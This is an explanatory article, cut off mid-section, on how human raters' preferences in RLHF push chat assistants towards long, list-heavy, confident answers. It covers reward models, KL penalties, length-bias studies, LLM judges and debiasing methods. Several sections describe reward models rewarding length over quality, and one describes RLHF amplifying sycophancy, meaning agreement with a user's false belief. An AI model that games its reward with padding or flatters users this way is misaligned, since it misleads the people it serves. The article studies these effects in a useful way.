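# How Rater Preferences Shaped the Style of Chat Assistants: Length, Formatting, Confident Tone and Favourite Words

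## How raters' choices become an assistant's style

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a language model that a developer has trained to answer questions and carry out requests in conversation. Assistants' answers share a recognizable style. They tend to be long, use bulleted lists with phrases in bold, and sound confident. They also use some words, most famously "delve", much more often than comparable human writing does. A common explanation is that this style comes from the preferences of raters, the people who compare or score a model's answers during training. If raters tend to prefer the longer or tidier of two answers, the model will learn to write that way.

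OpenAI gave a version of this explanation when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said the model was "often excessively verbose" and overused certain phrases, such as the reminder that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. It attributed these habits partly to bias in the training data, because "trainers prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive" ("trainers" here means raters). It also blamed over-optimization, which means pushing a model to raise its score past the point where the score still tracks what people want. The remark about trainers applies only to length, and OpenAI did not suggest that anyone liked the repeated phrases. The announcement contains no measurements of either habit.

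### From base model to assistant

Training starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. If a user types a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, since both occur on web pages. Several further stages turn it into an assistant. OpenAI's fullest public account of these stages is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from the base model GPT-3. OpenAI calls InstructGPT a sibling of ChatGPT and says it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, with slight differences in data collection.

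In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, contractors supplied the examples for about 13,000 prompts. For ChatGPT, raters wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and could consult suggestions from a model. The same workforce could therefore shape the assistant's style by writing answers as well as by choosing between them.

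Raters' choices produce preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked but no reason recorded. InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and every ranking breaks down into pairs (nine answers give 36). About 40 contractors shared the work, and to save money OpenAI had most comparisons judged by just one contractor each. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

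From these pairs the developer trains a reward model, which gives any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, present as the popular choice for the purpose. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

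Only the difference between the scores matters. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means that raters should choose A about 73% of the time. If raters choose A with probability P, the implied lead is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. The fit is far from perfect. When Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models with one group left out, the models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of the group left out. The small drop suggests that much of what the models learned applied across raters.

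In the last stage, preference training, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The algorithm for both InstructGPT and ChatGPT was proximal policy optimization, or PPO, and the whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward alone would be a poor guide, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to the text in its training pairs. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The aim becomes to maximize

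average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π₀ the fine-tuned model it started from. The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average, over the answers that π now writes, of the logarithm of π's probability for an answer divided by π₀'s. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and a small β lets the model drift far for the sake of reward. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way To Go*, a study of why RLHF makes answers longer, used 0.04 as their standard setting.

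Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but takes fewer steps. Rafailov and colleagues rewrote the formulas so that the language model itself serves as the reward model. An answer's implied reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. The developer can then train directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

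### How a slight preference grows

The penalized objective has an exact solution. For each prompt, the best possible model gives an answer the probability

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is a normalizing constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Every answer keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that rises exponentially with its reward. Because β is a small number and stands underneath the reward, small differences in reward turn into large differences in probability.

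Suppose two answers to the same prompt are alike except that one uses a bulleted list, and raters choose the one with the list 52% of the time. That is a very faint lean; it would take around 2,400 pairs to tell it from coin-tossing at the usual 95% level of confidence. A reward model that fits the choices exactly gives the list a lead of ln(52/48), about 0.08. To find the effect on the trained model, compare the odds of a list against no list before and after. The constant Z(x) cancels, and the odds rise by a factor of exp(0.08/β). At β = 0.1 the factor is about 2.2. At β = 0.04, the setting of Singhal and colleagues, it is about 7.4. How much this changes what a user sees depends on how common lists were to begin with:

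| Share of answers with a list before training | After, at β = 0.1 | After, at β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 28% |
| 20% | 36% | 65% |
| 50% | 69% | 88% |

So a barely noticeable split among raters can become a habit that every user notices in the assistant. At InstructGPT's setting of 0.02, the same calculation gives a factor of about 55, which is large enough to be a reason to doubt the calculation.

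It simplifies in several ways. It assumes that the reward model matches the 52% exactly, whereas a real one learns from limited data and can understate or exaggerate a preference. The preference for length was exaggerated in the one dataset with human labels that Singhal and colleagues examined, where raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time but the reward model's scores followed length closely. It also assumes that the two answers are otherwise equal. In real data, answers with lists may also contain more facts, which would then explain part of the 52%. Finally, doubling every reward score has the same effect as halving β, so β values from different laboratories are only roughly comparable.

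The calculation also assumes that training reaches the optimum. PPO only approximates it, and developers stop after a set amount of training. Even at the optimum, the formula limits what preference training can do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. Language models seldom assign exactly zero, but the probability of a whole answer can be so small that the effect is much the same. Raters can therefore promote a habit that the fine-tuned model already shows occasionally, but they have little power over one it never shows, because they never get to choose it.

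*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a more general account of when training makes a trait more common. The paper is about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but its central result holds for any measurable trait of an answer. At the ideal optimum, a trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponential factor exp(r/β) across the starting model's own answers. The change is very small if nearly all or nearly none of those answers have the trait. A trait may not become more common even if most raters favour it. Under light training, a few lopsided losses in the comparisons can outweigh many narrow wins, while under heavy training, the few answers with the highest scores can alone determine whether the trait becomes more or less common.

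Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the gap in reward between agreeing and correcting answers predicts changes in sycophancy. They took factual questions in which the user voiced a wrong belief, and for each one generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. They then sampled several answers per prompt from a fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from choosing among finished answers rather than from training, and lists or long words may not behave as agreement does.

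### Taste, instructions and haste

Saying that raters "preferred" a feature doesn't explain why they chose it. Some may simply like it. Singhal and colleagues point out, for example, that people may legitimately prefer longer answers that tell them more. A habit that began this way is a fault only insofar as the assistant takes it further than its users want.

Raters' choices also reflect the instructions they are given. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much and sometimes replied to a simple question that there was no one answer, even when the context made one fairly clear. They suspected that their guidelines, which told raters to reward epistemic humility, had led raters to reward hedging of any kind, and that the reward model had learned this preference. If so, the habit came from the researchers' instruction, and different raters with the same guidelines might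 well have produced it too. The researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the raters', since they wrote the guidelines and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

The guide for InstructGPT's final evaluations listed "Not giving overly long or rambling answers" as one mark of a helpful answer. That makes it less likely that ChatGPT's wordiness began as an instruction. The possibility remains, because OpenAI changed its guidelines during the InstructGPT project, and the ChatGPT announcement does not include the guidelines its raters used.

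Raters with a queue of comparisons to get through may also take shortcuts. They can see at a glance which of two answers is longer or has more headings, but finding out which is correct takes reading and perhaps some research. OpenAI's phrase about answers that "look more comprehensive" fits this explanation better than it fits a considered taste for detail, but direct evidence is thin. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for others to test, that strain at work shifts what raters reward. The documented strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers face disturbing material at high volume. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered an anonymous survey, none called the pay unfair and six found the work repetitive. These answers don't suggest harsh conditions, but the sample was small and voluntary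 and came from one early project.

The arithmetic in the same paper is useful whatever causes the lean. If one judgement in five comes from raters whose circumstances shift their choices by 15 percentage points, the whole dataset shifts by three, for example from 50% to 53%. The gap in reward is then about 0.12, one and a half times the gap in the example with lists. Collecting more labels does not help, because random errors cancel out as the data grow but a lean that many raters share does not. Shared conditions also make a workforce less informative than its size suggests. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. They chose the correlation for illustration, since no one has measured it among raters of this kind.

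A preference pair shows which response a rater chose, but not whether the rater liked it better, was following the guidelines or was rushing. An experiment could separate these causes by giving the same raters new guidelines or more time and checking whether their choices change. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions and the rating interface's design affect the data.

### What it takes to trace a habit to raters

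The path from a rater's choice to an assistant's style has several steps, and a claim of tracing can fail at any of them. Four links need evidence:

1. Raters prefer the feature. Between answers of similar quality, the one that has it wins more than half the time.
2. The reward encodes the feature. The score goes up when someone adds the feature to an answer and changes nothing else. Under DPO, which has no separate reward model, one has to check the implied reward.
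3. Training amplifies the feature. It is more common after preference training than in the fine-tuned model just before.
4. Rival causes do not explain the feature equally well.

In its 2022 statement, OpenAI said that raters preferred longer answers, and by mentioning over-optimization it in effect also made a claim about the reward and the training. The statement deserves some weight because the company had the data to know and little to gain from blaming its own process. But it is still testimony, and OpenAI's announcement didn't include what an outsider would need to check it: the preference pairs, the reward model, and copies of the assistant from before and after preference training.

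A habit of style may have causes other than raters' choices, and each has to be ruled out separately. A base model may already have the habit from the web pages and books it was pretrained on, which a count of its own output would show. A model fine-tuned on long or formulaic example answers will also write more of them before any rater compares anything. Such examples explain little about the length of InstructGPT's replies. They averaged 38 tokens (words or pieces of words) for prompts that contractors had written and 88 for prompts from customers, so imitating them would have produced short replies. The conversations added for ChatGPT may have been longer, but the announcement gives no figures. Those conversations are also the most likely source of the line about being a language model trained by OpenAI, since a base model would have been unlikely to write it unprompted and raters could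 favour it only once it had begun to appear.

Developers can also use a language model as a judge to compare answers in place of people, sometimes with no human contribution beyond a written set of criteria. A style that comes out of this training reflects the judge's preferences. If the judge went through preference training itself, human raters may still have shaped the style indirectly, but showing this would require establishing the same links for the judge.

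## Length in three preference datasets

By 2023 several groups of researchers had noticed that RLHF made models write longer answers, but most of them attributed this to a quirk of PPO. Singhal and colleagues investigated where the extra length came from. Their results are dated, since they used publicly available datasets and a model with seven billion parameters, small by today's standards, but they provided the evidence missing from OpenAI's announcement.

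### Human labels, upvotes and synthetic labels

The study used three datasets. OpenAI's WebGPT dataset holds 19,600 comparisons in which human raters chose between two long answers to an open-ended question. For Stack, the researchers took 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange's technical question sites and treated the answer with more upvotes as the better one. RLCD holds 40,000 pairs of chat replies with synthetic labels. Its creators prompted a model to write a good reply and a bad one, for example by telling it to be unhelpful in the second case, and labelled the reply that was meant to be good as preferred.

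For each dataset, Singhal and colleagues started from a publicly available fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA-7B. They trained a reward model on the dataset's preference pairs, ran PPO against it, and compared the model's answers to the same 500 test prompts before and after PPO. In a side experiment, they trained with DPO instead.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Mean tokens before training | After PPO | After DPO |
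|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human raters) | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 164 |
| Stack (upvotes) | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 248 |
| RLCD (synthetic) | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 68 |

Answers grew longer in all six runs, and on WebGPT they more than doubled under PPO. The Stack figures probably understate the effect, because the researchers cut answers off at about 256 tokens and the Stack model tended to go on indefinitely without a cap.

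Only the 55.7% figure comes from people whose job was to compare answers. The upvotes come from visitors to a website. Nobody chose between replies in RLCD, where the longer reply was usually labelled as the better one because the model wrote less when told to be unhelpful. The strongest bias towards length is therefore in the dataset without raters, so not every length bias reflects human taste.

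PPO itself probably did not cause the longer answers, since DPO lengthened them too. The researchers also trained a reward model on preferences for harmless answers, where a short refusal is often the safest reply. Its scores fell slightly as answers got longer (a correlation of about −0.3), and PPO with that reward did not make answers longer. This was a single side experiment, but it suggests that length depends on which answers the reward model scores highly.

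### How much of the reward came from length

A longer answer might score higher because of its length or because training also improved it in other ways. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bucket. They called the result the weighted reward gain, and in a later version of the paper the non-length reward gain:

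weighted reward gain = Σ (n_b / N) · (after_b − before_b)

Here after_b and before_b are the average rewards in bucket b, n_b is the number of answers in that bucket from both models together, and N is the total number of answers.

Suppose that 90% of answers are short and score 0, while 10% are long and score 1. If training only reverses these proportions, the average reward rises from 0.1 to 0.9, but the weighted reward gain is zero because answers of each length score the same as before. If training also raised scores by 0.1 at each length, the total gain would be 0.9 and the weighted gain 0.1, so about 11% of the improvement would be independent of length.

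The researchers measured the gain at their standard KL penalty (0.04) and at a stronger one (0.12):

| Dataset and penalty | Total reward gain | Weighted reward gain | Share not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, standard | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% |
| WebGPT, strong | 0.20 | 0.03 | 15.1% |
| Stack, standard | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% |
| Stack, strong | 0.67 | 0.37 | 56.5% |
| RLCD, standard | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% |
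| RLCD, strong | 0.61 | 0.12 | 19.1% |

On WebGPT and RLCD, most of the improvement came from moving to longer answers. An answer 40 tokens longer often gained more reward than PPO added at a fixed length. On Stack, length accounted for less than half of the improvement. The researchers explain the difference in two ways. Technical questions may demand more than length, and the Stack answers were already so close to the length cap that they had little room to grow. If the cap was the main reason, Stack is a weaker exception to the pattern in the other two datasets.

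The 2.0% for WebGPT deserves some caution because training changed the lengths so much that few buckets held many answers from both models. The researchers added the runs with a stronger penalty for this reason, and the 15.1% is the safer figure. The method also attributes to length the effects of anything that comes with it. If longer answers contain more relevant facts and the reward model scores facts, the gain still disappears within the buckets. The analysis didn't lengthen answers while keeping their content the same, so it can't show that length itself raises the reward.

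### Why a modest imbalance became a strong signal

The WebGPT reward model learned a much stronger preference for longer answers than the raters had. Raters chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time, and a model that had learned only this would have given longer answers a reward about 0.23 higher, which is ln(55.7/44.3). Among eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was 0.72, where 1 would mean that reward rose in a straight line with length. The correlation was 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD.

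To see how this happened, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs over several passes of reward model training. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the preferred answer's. A large positive difference means the model is confidently right, and a large negative one means it is confidently wrong. Most pairs stayed near zero, so the model had learned almost nothing from them. The longer answer was overwhelmingly the preferred one in the pairs the model got confidently right, and mostly the rejected one in those it got confidently wrong.

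A likely explanation is that raters have many reasons for their choices, such as a wrong date or an answer that misses the point of the question, and most of these are hard for a small model to detect. Length is easy to detect and helps a little in predicting choices on every topic. The WebGPT reward model predicted 61.5% of the raters' choices on held-out pairs, not far above the 55.7% from always picking the longer answer. A 13-billion-parameter reward model did only slightly better than the 7-billion one. The imbalance in the data doesn't fully explain the correlation either. When the researchers evened out the lengths in RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. The section on removing length from the reward covers such corrections.

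Reward models have changed since then. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models scored correct solutions to school-level maths problems above incorrect ones. An older model built on DeBERTa did so 83.7% of the time when the correct solution was wordy, but only 49.5% of the time when it was concise, about the rate expected by chance. Four newer models all did better when the correct solution was concise. One of them, Skywork-Qwen-8B, succeeded 84.9% of the time with concise solutions and 71.0% with wordy ones. Evidently, not every reward model still favours length, though these models may behave differently on open-ended questions, which lack the clear right answers of maths.

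### Rewarding length alone

If length accounts for most of the reward, a reward that measures nothing else should do much of the same work. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

An answer earns the full point at the target length and less as it moves away in either direction. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. For comparison, the researchers also dropped the KL penalty in one run, and in another test they did no training at all and just picked the longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned model. Model judges then compared the results with ordinary answers from the fine-tuned model. Each cell gives the win rate, with the mean length in tokens in brackets:

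| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the first two rows are practically the same. By this test, a reward model trained on thousands of preferences did no better than a word count. In direct comparisons with the standard model, the length-only model won 48% of the time on WebGPT and RLCD. It won only 43% on Stack, so the learned reward had some benefit beyond length there, which the earlier test did not detect.

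Length alone does not explain the judges' choices. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and did no better than an ordinary answer, while the length-only model averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of its comparisons. Standard PPO wrote nearly twice as much as the length-only model but did almost no better. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains this pattern. It discourages repetition and other strange text, so the model can only reach the target length by writing fuller, more descriptive answers. If they are right, rewarding length alone can improve answers as a side effect.

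The paper's sample answers show both good and bad results of standard PPO. Before training, when asked which mixture a strong magnet would separate, the model chose paper cups and plastic cups. After training, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, but it added more than a hundred words of explanation, including a reason for rejecting each other option, and got some of the physics wrong. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the model gave one sentence about muscle memory before training. Afterwards, it wrote a paragraph that mentioned medical conditions and medication and concluded that the matter was mostly one of "choice and comfort".

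### Do model judges favour length more than people do?

Those win rates came from 12 simulated raters built on OpenAI models, including early versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Singhal and colleagues warned that these raters might have a length bias of their own, and so put more weight on their other measurements.

The warning was reasonable. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare answers to three creative prompts, one of which asked for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 leaned towards the longer answer, and when the gap was large it chose that answer almost every time. Since the longer answers might have been better, the researchers then turned to conversations from an Anthropic dataset that records which reply a human rater chose. People leaned towards longer replies too. GPT-4 usually agreed with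 them when they chose the longer reply, but much less often when they chose the shorter. Saito's group summed this up in one number:

verbosity bias = P(judge disagrees | rater chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees | rater chose the longer)

GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428, where zero would mean that length made no difference to agreement.

These numbers probably overstate how far the models differ from people. If a judge and a group of raters each choose the longer reply in 60 of 100 pairs and disagree on 30, the disagreements must split evenly, 15 in each direction. The judge then disagrees on 15 of the 40 pairs where the raters chose the shorter reply (37.5%) and on 15 of the 60 where they chose the longer (25%). The formula gives a bias of 0.125, although the judge chooses the longer reply as often as the raters do.

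Counting the disagreements in each direction avoids this problem. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) did this in *LFQA-HP-1M* for about 1,400 pairs of long answers with human preferences. GPT-4o chose the longer answer against the human choice 248 times and the shorter one 171 times, so it favoured length about five percentage points more often than people did. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, at 248 to 184. For Llama 4 Scout the counts were 232 and 199, a difference small enough to be chance. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, found that they favoured the longer answer an average of 4.7 points more often than human raters did, ranging from 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini to slightly below zero for Phi-4-mini. When people called a pair a tie but a judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, which is the paper's most direct evidence that judges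 favour length.

Other recent results vary with the judge and the task. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models favoured longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o also marked down padding but still gave credit for completeness. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that medical answers ranked 1.31 places better for each doubling in length, but it had no human comparison, so the longer answers may have deserved their higher rank. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which used questions about software code, length explained only about 3% of the variation in the gap between model and human scores.

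The judges in the 2023 study belonged to the same generation as the ones Saito's group tested, so some of the wins in the table above probably reflect the judges' bias toward longer answers. This affects only the win rates, since the growth in length, the correlations with reward and the weighted reward gain didn't depend on judges.

### Useful detail or padding

Even a strong preference for length may be sensible, and Singhal and colleagues say that their length-only result does not prove that the preference judgements were flawed. Saito and colleagues borrowed their measure from fairness research, which aims to stop decisions from depending on traits such as gender or race, but they point out that a good judge should take length into account. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reports a 2024 analysis that goes further, arguing that longer answers win mainly because they carry more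 information.

Some of the extra text is information. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) reports a hand count of the content in 500 answers from ten models. Most of it either answered the question or added related facts, but about 18% was irrelevant and another 5% was conversational filler. People seem to make a similar distinction when they choose between answers. Jahan and colleagues predicted people's preferences from nine measures of quality and found that coherence and completeness counted most in an answer's favour, though conciseness also helped. Complete answers are usually longer, so raters who want them will often choose the longer answer even if they don't care about length itself.

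The best recent evidence on whether length itself changes people's choices comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which 51 practising lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The better document was longer in 99.3% of the pairs, and the lawyers preferred it 66.9% of the time. The researchers then reversed the lengths by keeping the best document in a pair and generating a new version of the weaker one, which was longer than the best document by as much as the old version had been shorter. If the best document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version had about 1,300. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs. The best document won 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% in the original comparisons.

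Yang's group used a simple model to divide up the original result. They assumed that being longer helps a document as much as being shorter hurts it. If L is the advantage from length and Q the advantage from everything else, then

before: 0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L
after: 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

This gives 13.3 percentage points for length and 7.0 for everything else, so roughly two thirds of the better document's lead was associated with its length. The estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and the share left for other qualities could be anywhere from about 6% to 57%. The researchers also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't separate bias from good judgement, because a model that has to write 600 more words may well add useful analysis. However, one result suggests that the lawyers used length as a shortcut. In the original pairs, they were no more likely to prefer the longer document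 when it was ahead by 1,000 words than when it was ahead by 300. If they had been weighing the extra content, a bigger difference would probably have mattered more.

Elsewhere the human preference for length ranges from slight to very strong. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that the chosen answers in its human preference data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In *PRIMEAPE*, people comparing answers in Hindi for relevance preferred the longer one 85.6% of the time. Preferring longer answers can also be harmful when the extra length doesn't make them better. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the clinical answers that won pairwise comparisons were systematically longer but did not score higher on the qualities that matter for patient safety.

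*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) presented answers as text or audio and found that listeners were less sensitive to length than readers. If people valued longer answers only for their content, hearing the same words should have made little difference. Readers can judge length at a glance, and *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a French government site where the public compares chatbots, warns that some users may vote on such cues without reading both answers carefully. But listeners may also have had less patience for extra detail because they could not skim it.

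## Removing length from the reward

Changing the reward is a more direct way to test whether assistants need their extra length. A developer can take length out of the score and train the assistant again. If the answers get shorter but stay as good, the extra length was unnecessary; if quality drops, at least some of it was useful. Researchers have published many such corrections since 2023, mostly to improve reward models, but their results also show how much of an assistant's length comes from the reward.

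### A charge for every token

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for each token:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − α · L(y)

where L(y) is the answer's length in tokens and α is the charge per token. Suppose a user asks for the boiling point of water at sea level. One answer gives it in 20 tokens and scores 1.0. Another takes 120 tokens, most of them about the history of the Celsius scale, and scores 1.5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters should choose the longer answer about 62% of the time. With α set at 0.01, the scores fall to 0.8 and 0.3, and the short answer now leads by half a point.

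Now suppose the user asks how to jump-start a car. One answer has 160 tokens, explains the order in which to connect the cables, and scores 2.0. Another has 60 tokens, leaves out the order, and scores 1.5. The same length penalty reduces the scores to 0.4 and 0.9, so the incomplete answer ranks higher. In both examples, the longer answer had 100 extra tokens and scored half a point higher before the penalty. The formula doesn't take the question into account, so it penalizes necessary steps as heavily as padding.

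The right value of α is also hard to find. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out that the relation between reward and length shifts during training as the assistant's answers change. They tuned α by trial and error, and the length penalty did improve answers of a given length. They also tried a larger KL penalty, which limited the growth in length but kept the model so close to its starting point that it won fewer comparisons.

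Another option is to balance the preference pairs by length before training the reward model. For every pair in which raters preferred an answer that was, for example, 30 tokens longer, the developer keeps one in which they preferred an answer 30 tokens shorter. Singhal and colleagues tried this and several related changes to the data. According to Chen and colleagues, the changes either made the reward model less accurate or left much of its correlation with length in place.

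### Splitting the score in two

*ODIN* changes the reward model itself. A reward model normally ends in a linear layer, a set of weights that turns the model's internal features of an answer into one number. Chen's group added a second set of weights, so that every answer receives a quality score Q and a length score S. Training fits the sum Q + S to the raters' choices in the usual way, while also making two other quantities as small as possible:

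|corr(Q, length)| − corr(S, length)

|w_Q · w_S|

The first pushes the correlation between Q and length towards zero and the correlation between S and length towards one. The second keeps the weights w_Q and w_S at right angles, so they draw on different features. After training, the developer discards S and uses only Q as the reward.

Chen's group tested this with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to about zero. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, even though raters had chosen the longer answer in 66% of those pairs.

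A correlation of zero between length and reward rules out only a straight-line relation, and the real one may be curved. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, therefore estimated the curve first. They trained an ordinary reward model, then a small network to predict the reward model's score from an answer's length alone. The predicted reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes dipped. A fixed penalty per token would be too small for short answers or too large for long ones.

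The researchers continued training the reward model on the preference pairs instead of simply subtracting this curve from the reward. They penalized any correlation between the reward model's scores and the network's predictions. They alternated between training the two models, eight steps each, so that the network could learn any remaining length bias. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) avoids retraining by estimating the bias from a batch of answers that the reward model has already scored.

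Zhao's group compared their method with ODIN, using 30,000 of Anthropic's human preference pairs and two open models. The table combines their results with those from the original ODIN paper. The last column is calculated from the two before it and the share of pairs in which raters chose the longer answer (66% for OpenAssistant, 58% for Anthropic).

| Data, model and reward | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy where raters chose the longer | Accuracy where raters chose the shorter | How often the longer answer scores higher |
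|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, Vicuna-7B, standard | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% | 78% |
| OpenAssistant, Vicuna-7B, ODIN | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% | 73% |
| Anthropic, Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Anthropic, Qwen2.5-7B, ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Anthropic, Qwen2.5-7B, fitted curve | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |
| Anthropic, Gemma2-9B, standard | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% | 69% |
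| Anthropic, Gemma2-9B, ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% | 63% |
| Anthropic, Gemma2-9B, fitted curve | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% | 54% |

All three standard reward models scored the longer answer higher more often than the raters preferred it, the same exaggeration that Singhal and colleagues found. ODIN removed only part of it. On OpenAssistant, the longer answer still scored higher in 73% of pairs, even though scores no longer correlated with length overall. This is possible because ODIN calculates the correlation over answers to many different prompts, whereas raters compare two answers to the same prompt. The fitted curve lowered the figure to about the raters' own rate or slightly below it.

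Overall accuracy hardly changed in any of these tests. The corrected models lost accuracy on pairs where raters chose the longer answer and gained about as much on the others. So the standard models' strong bias toward longer answers did not help them predict raters' choices.

### Pairs that differ in only one respect

Both methods learn from natural pairs, in which length and content change together. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, generated pairs in which only one of them changes. They started with 50,000 pairs from a large public collection in which the preferred answer was also clearly longer, and used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite the answers. Some rewrites kept the meaning but changed the length, for example by adding or deleting filler. Others kept the length but changed the content, for example by swapping a correct fact for a wrong one.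 A classifier checked whether the meaning had stayed the same or changed as intended.

The first kind of rewrite directly tests whether the reward depends on length. When a reward model scores a long answer A above a short answer B, the researchers cut A to B's length without changing its meaning and score the pair again. If B now scores higher, the model had preferred A for its length. They called a pair length-biased if more than half of such rewrites reversed the ranking, and 47% of the pairs met this standard. The researchers had selected pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, so that figure does not apply to preference data in general.

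To correct the bias, Kim and colleagues trained the reward model to prefer B over the shortened A in the pairs that had flipped. They also trained it to prefer each original answer over one of the same length with worse content. The two sets together contained about 412,000 training examples. The new labels for flipped pairs come from the reward model's reversed choices, so they are only as reliable as that model's judgement of two equally long answers.

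The accuracy results suggest that the correction removed the reward model's preference for length but left it with little ability to judge quality. The researchers took votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers, and kept only those for a much shorter answer. The original model, which had three billion parameters, matched 24.9% of these votes, and the corrected one matched 49.3%, about what guessing would achieve. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, average accuracy rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%, which is also close to guessing.

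### Questions that need a long answer

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) looked for cases like the jump-start example in WebGPT, where Singhal and colleagues had found the strongest effect of length. They argue that people want different lengths for different questions. A request to "explain like I'm five" calls for a fuller reply than a question about what makes garlic spicy. If they are right, a correction that suppresses length everywhere should do harm wherever raters had good reason to choose the longer answer.

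Their results for Vicuna-7B fit this argument. The standard reward model matched raters' choices 80.6% of the time when they preferred the longer answer and 35.8% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. With ODIN, these rates were 54.9% and 61.0%. Overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 57.9%, a much larger loss than in ODIN's own test. Balancing the pairs by length instead reduced accuracy to 59.1%. On this dataset, then, length carried information about raters' preferences that the corrected model could not recover from the content.

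Their own method keeps the length score and adjusts its weight for each question:

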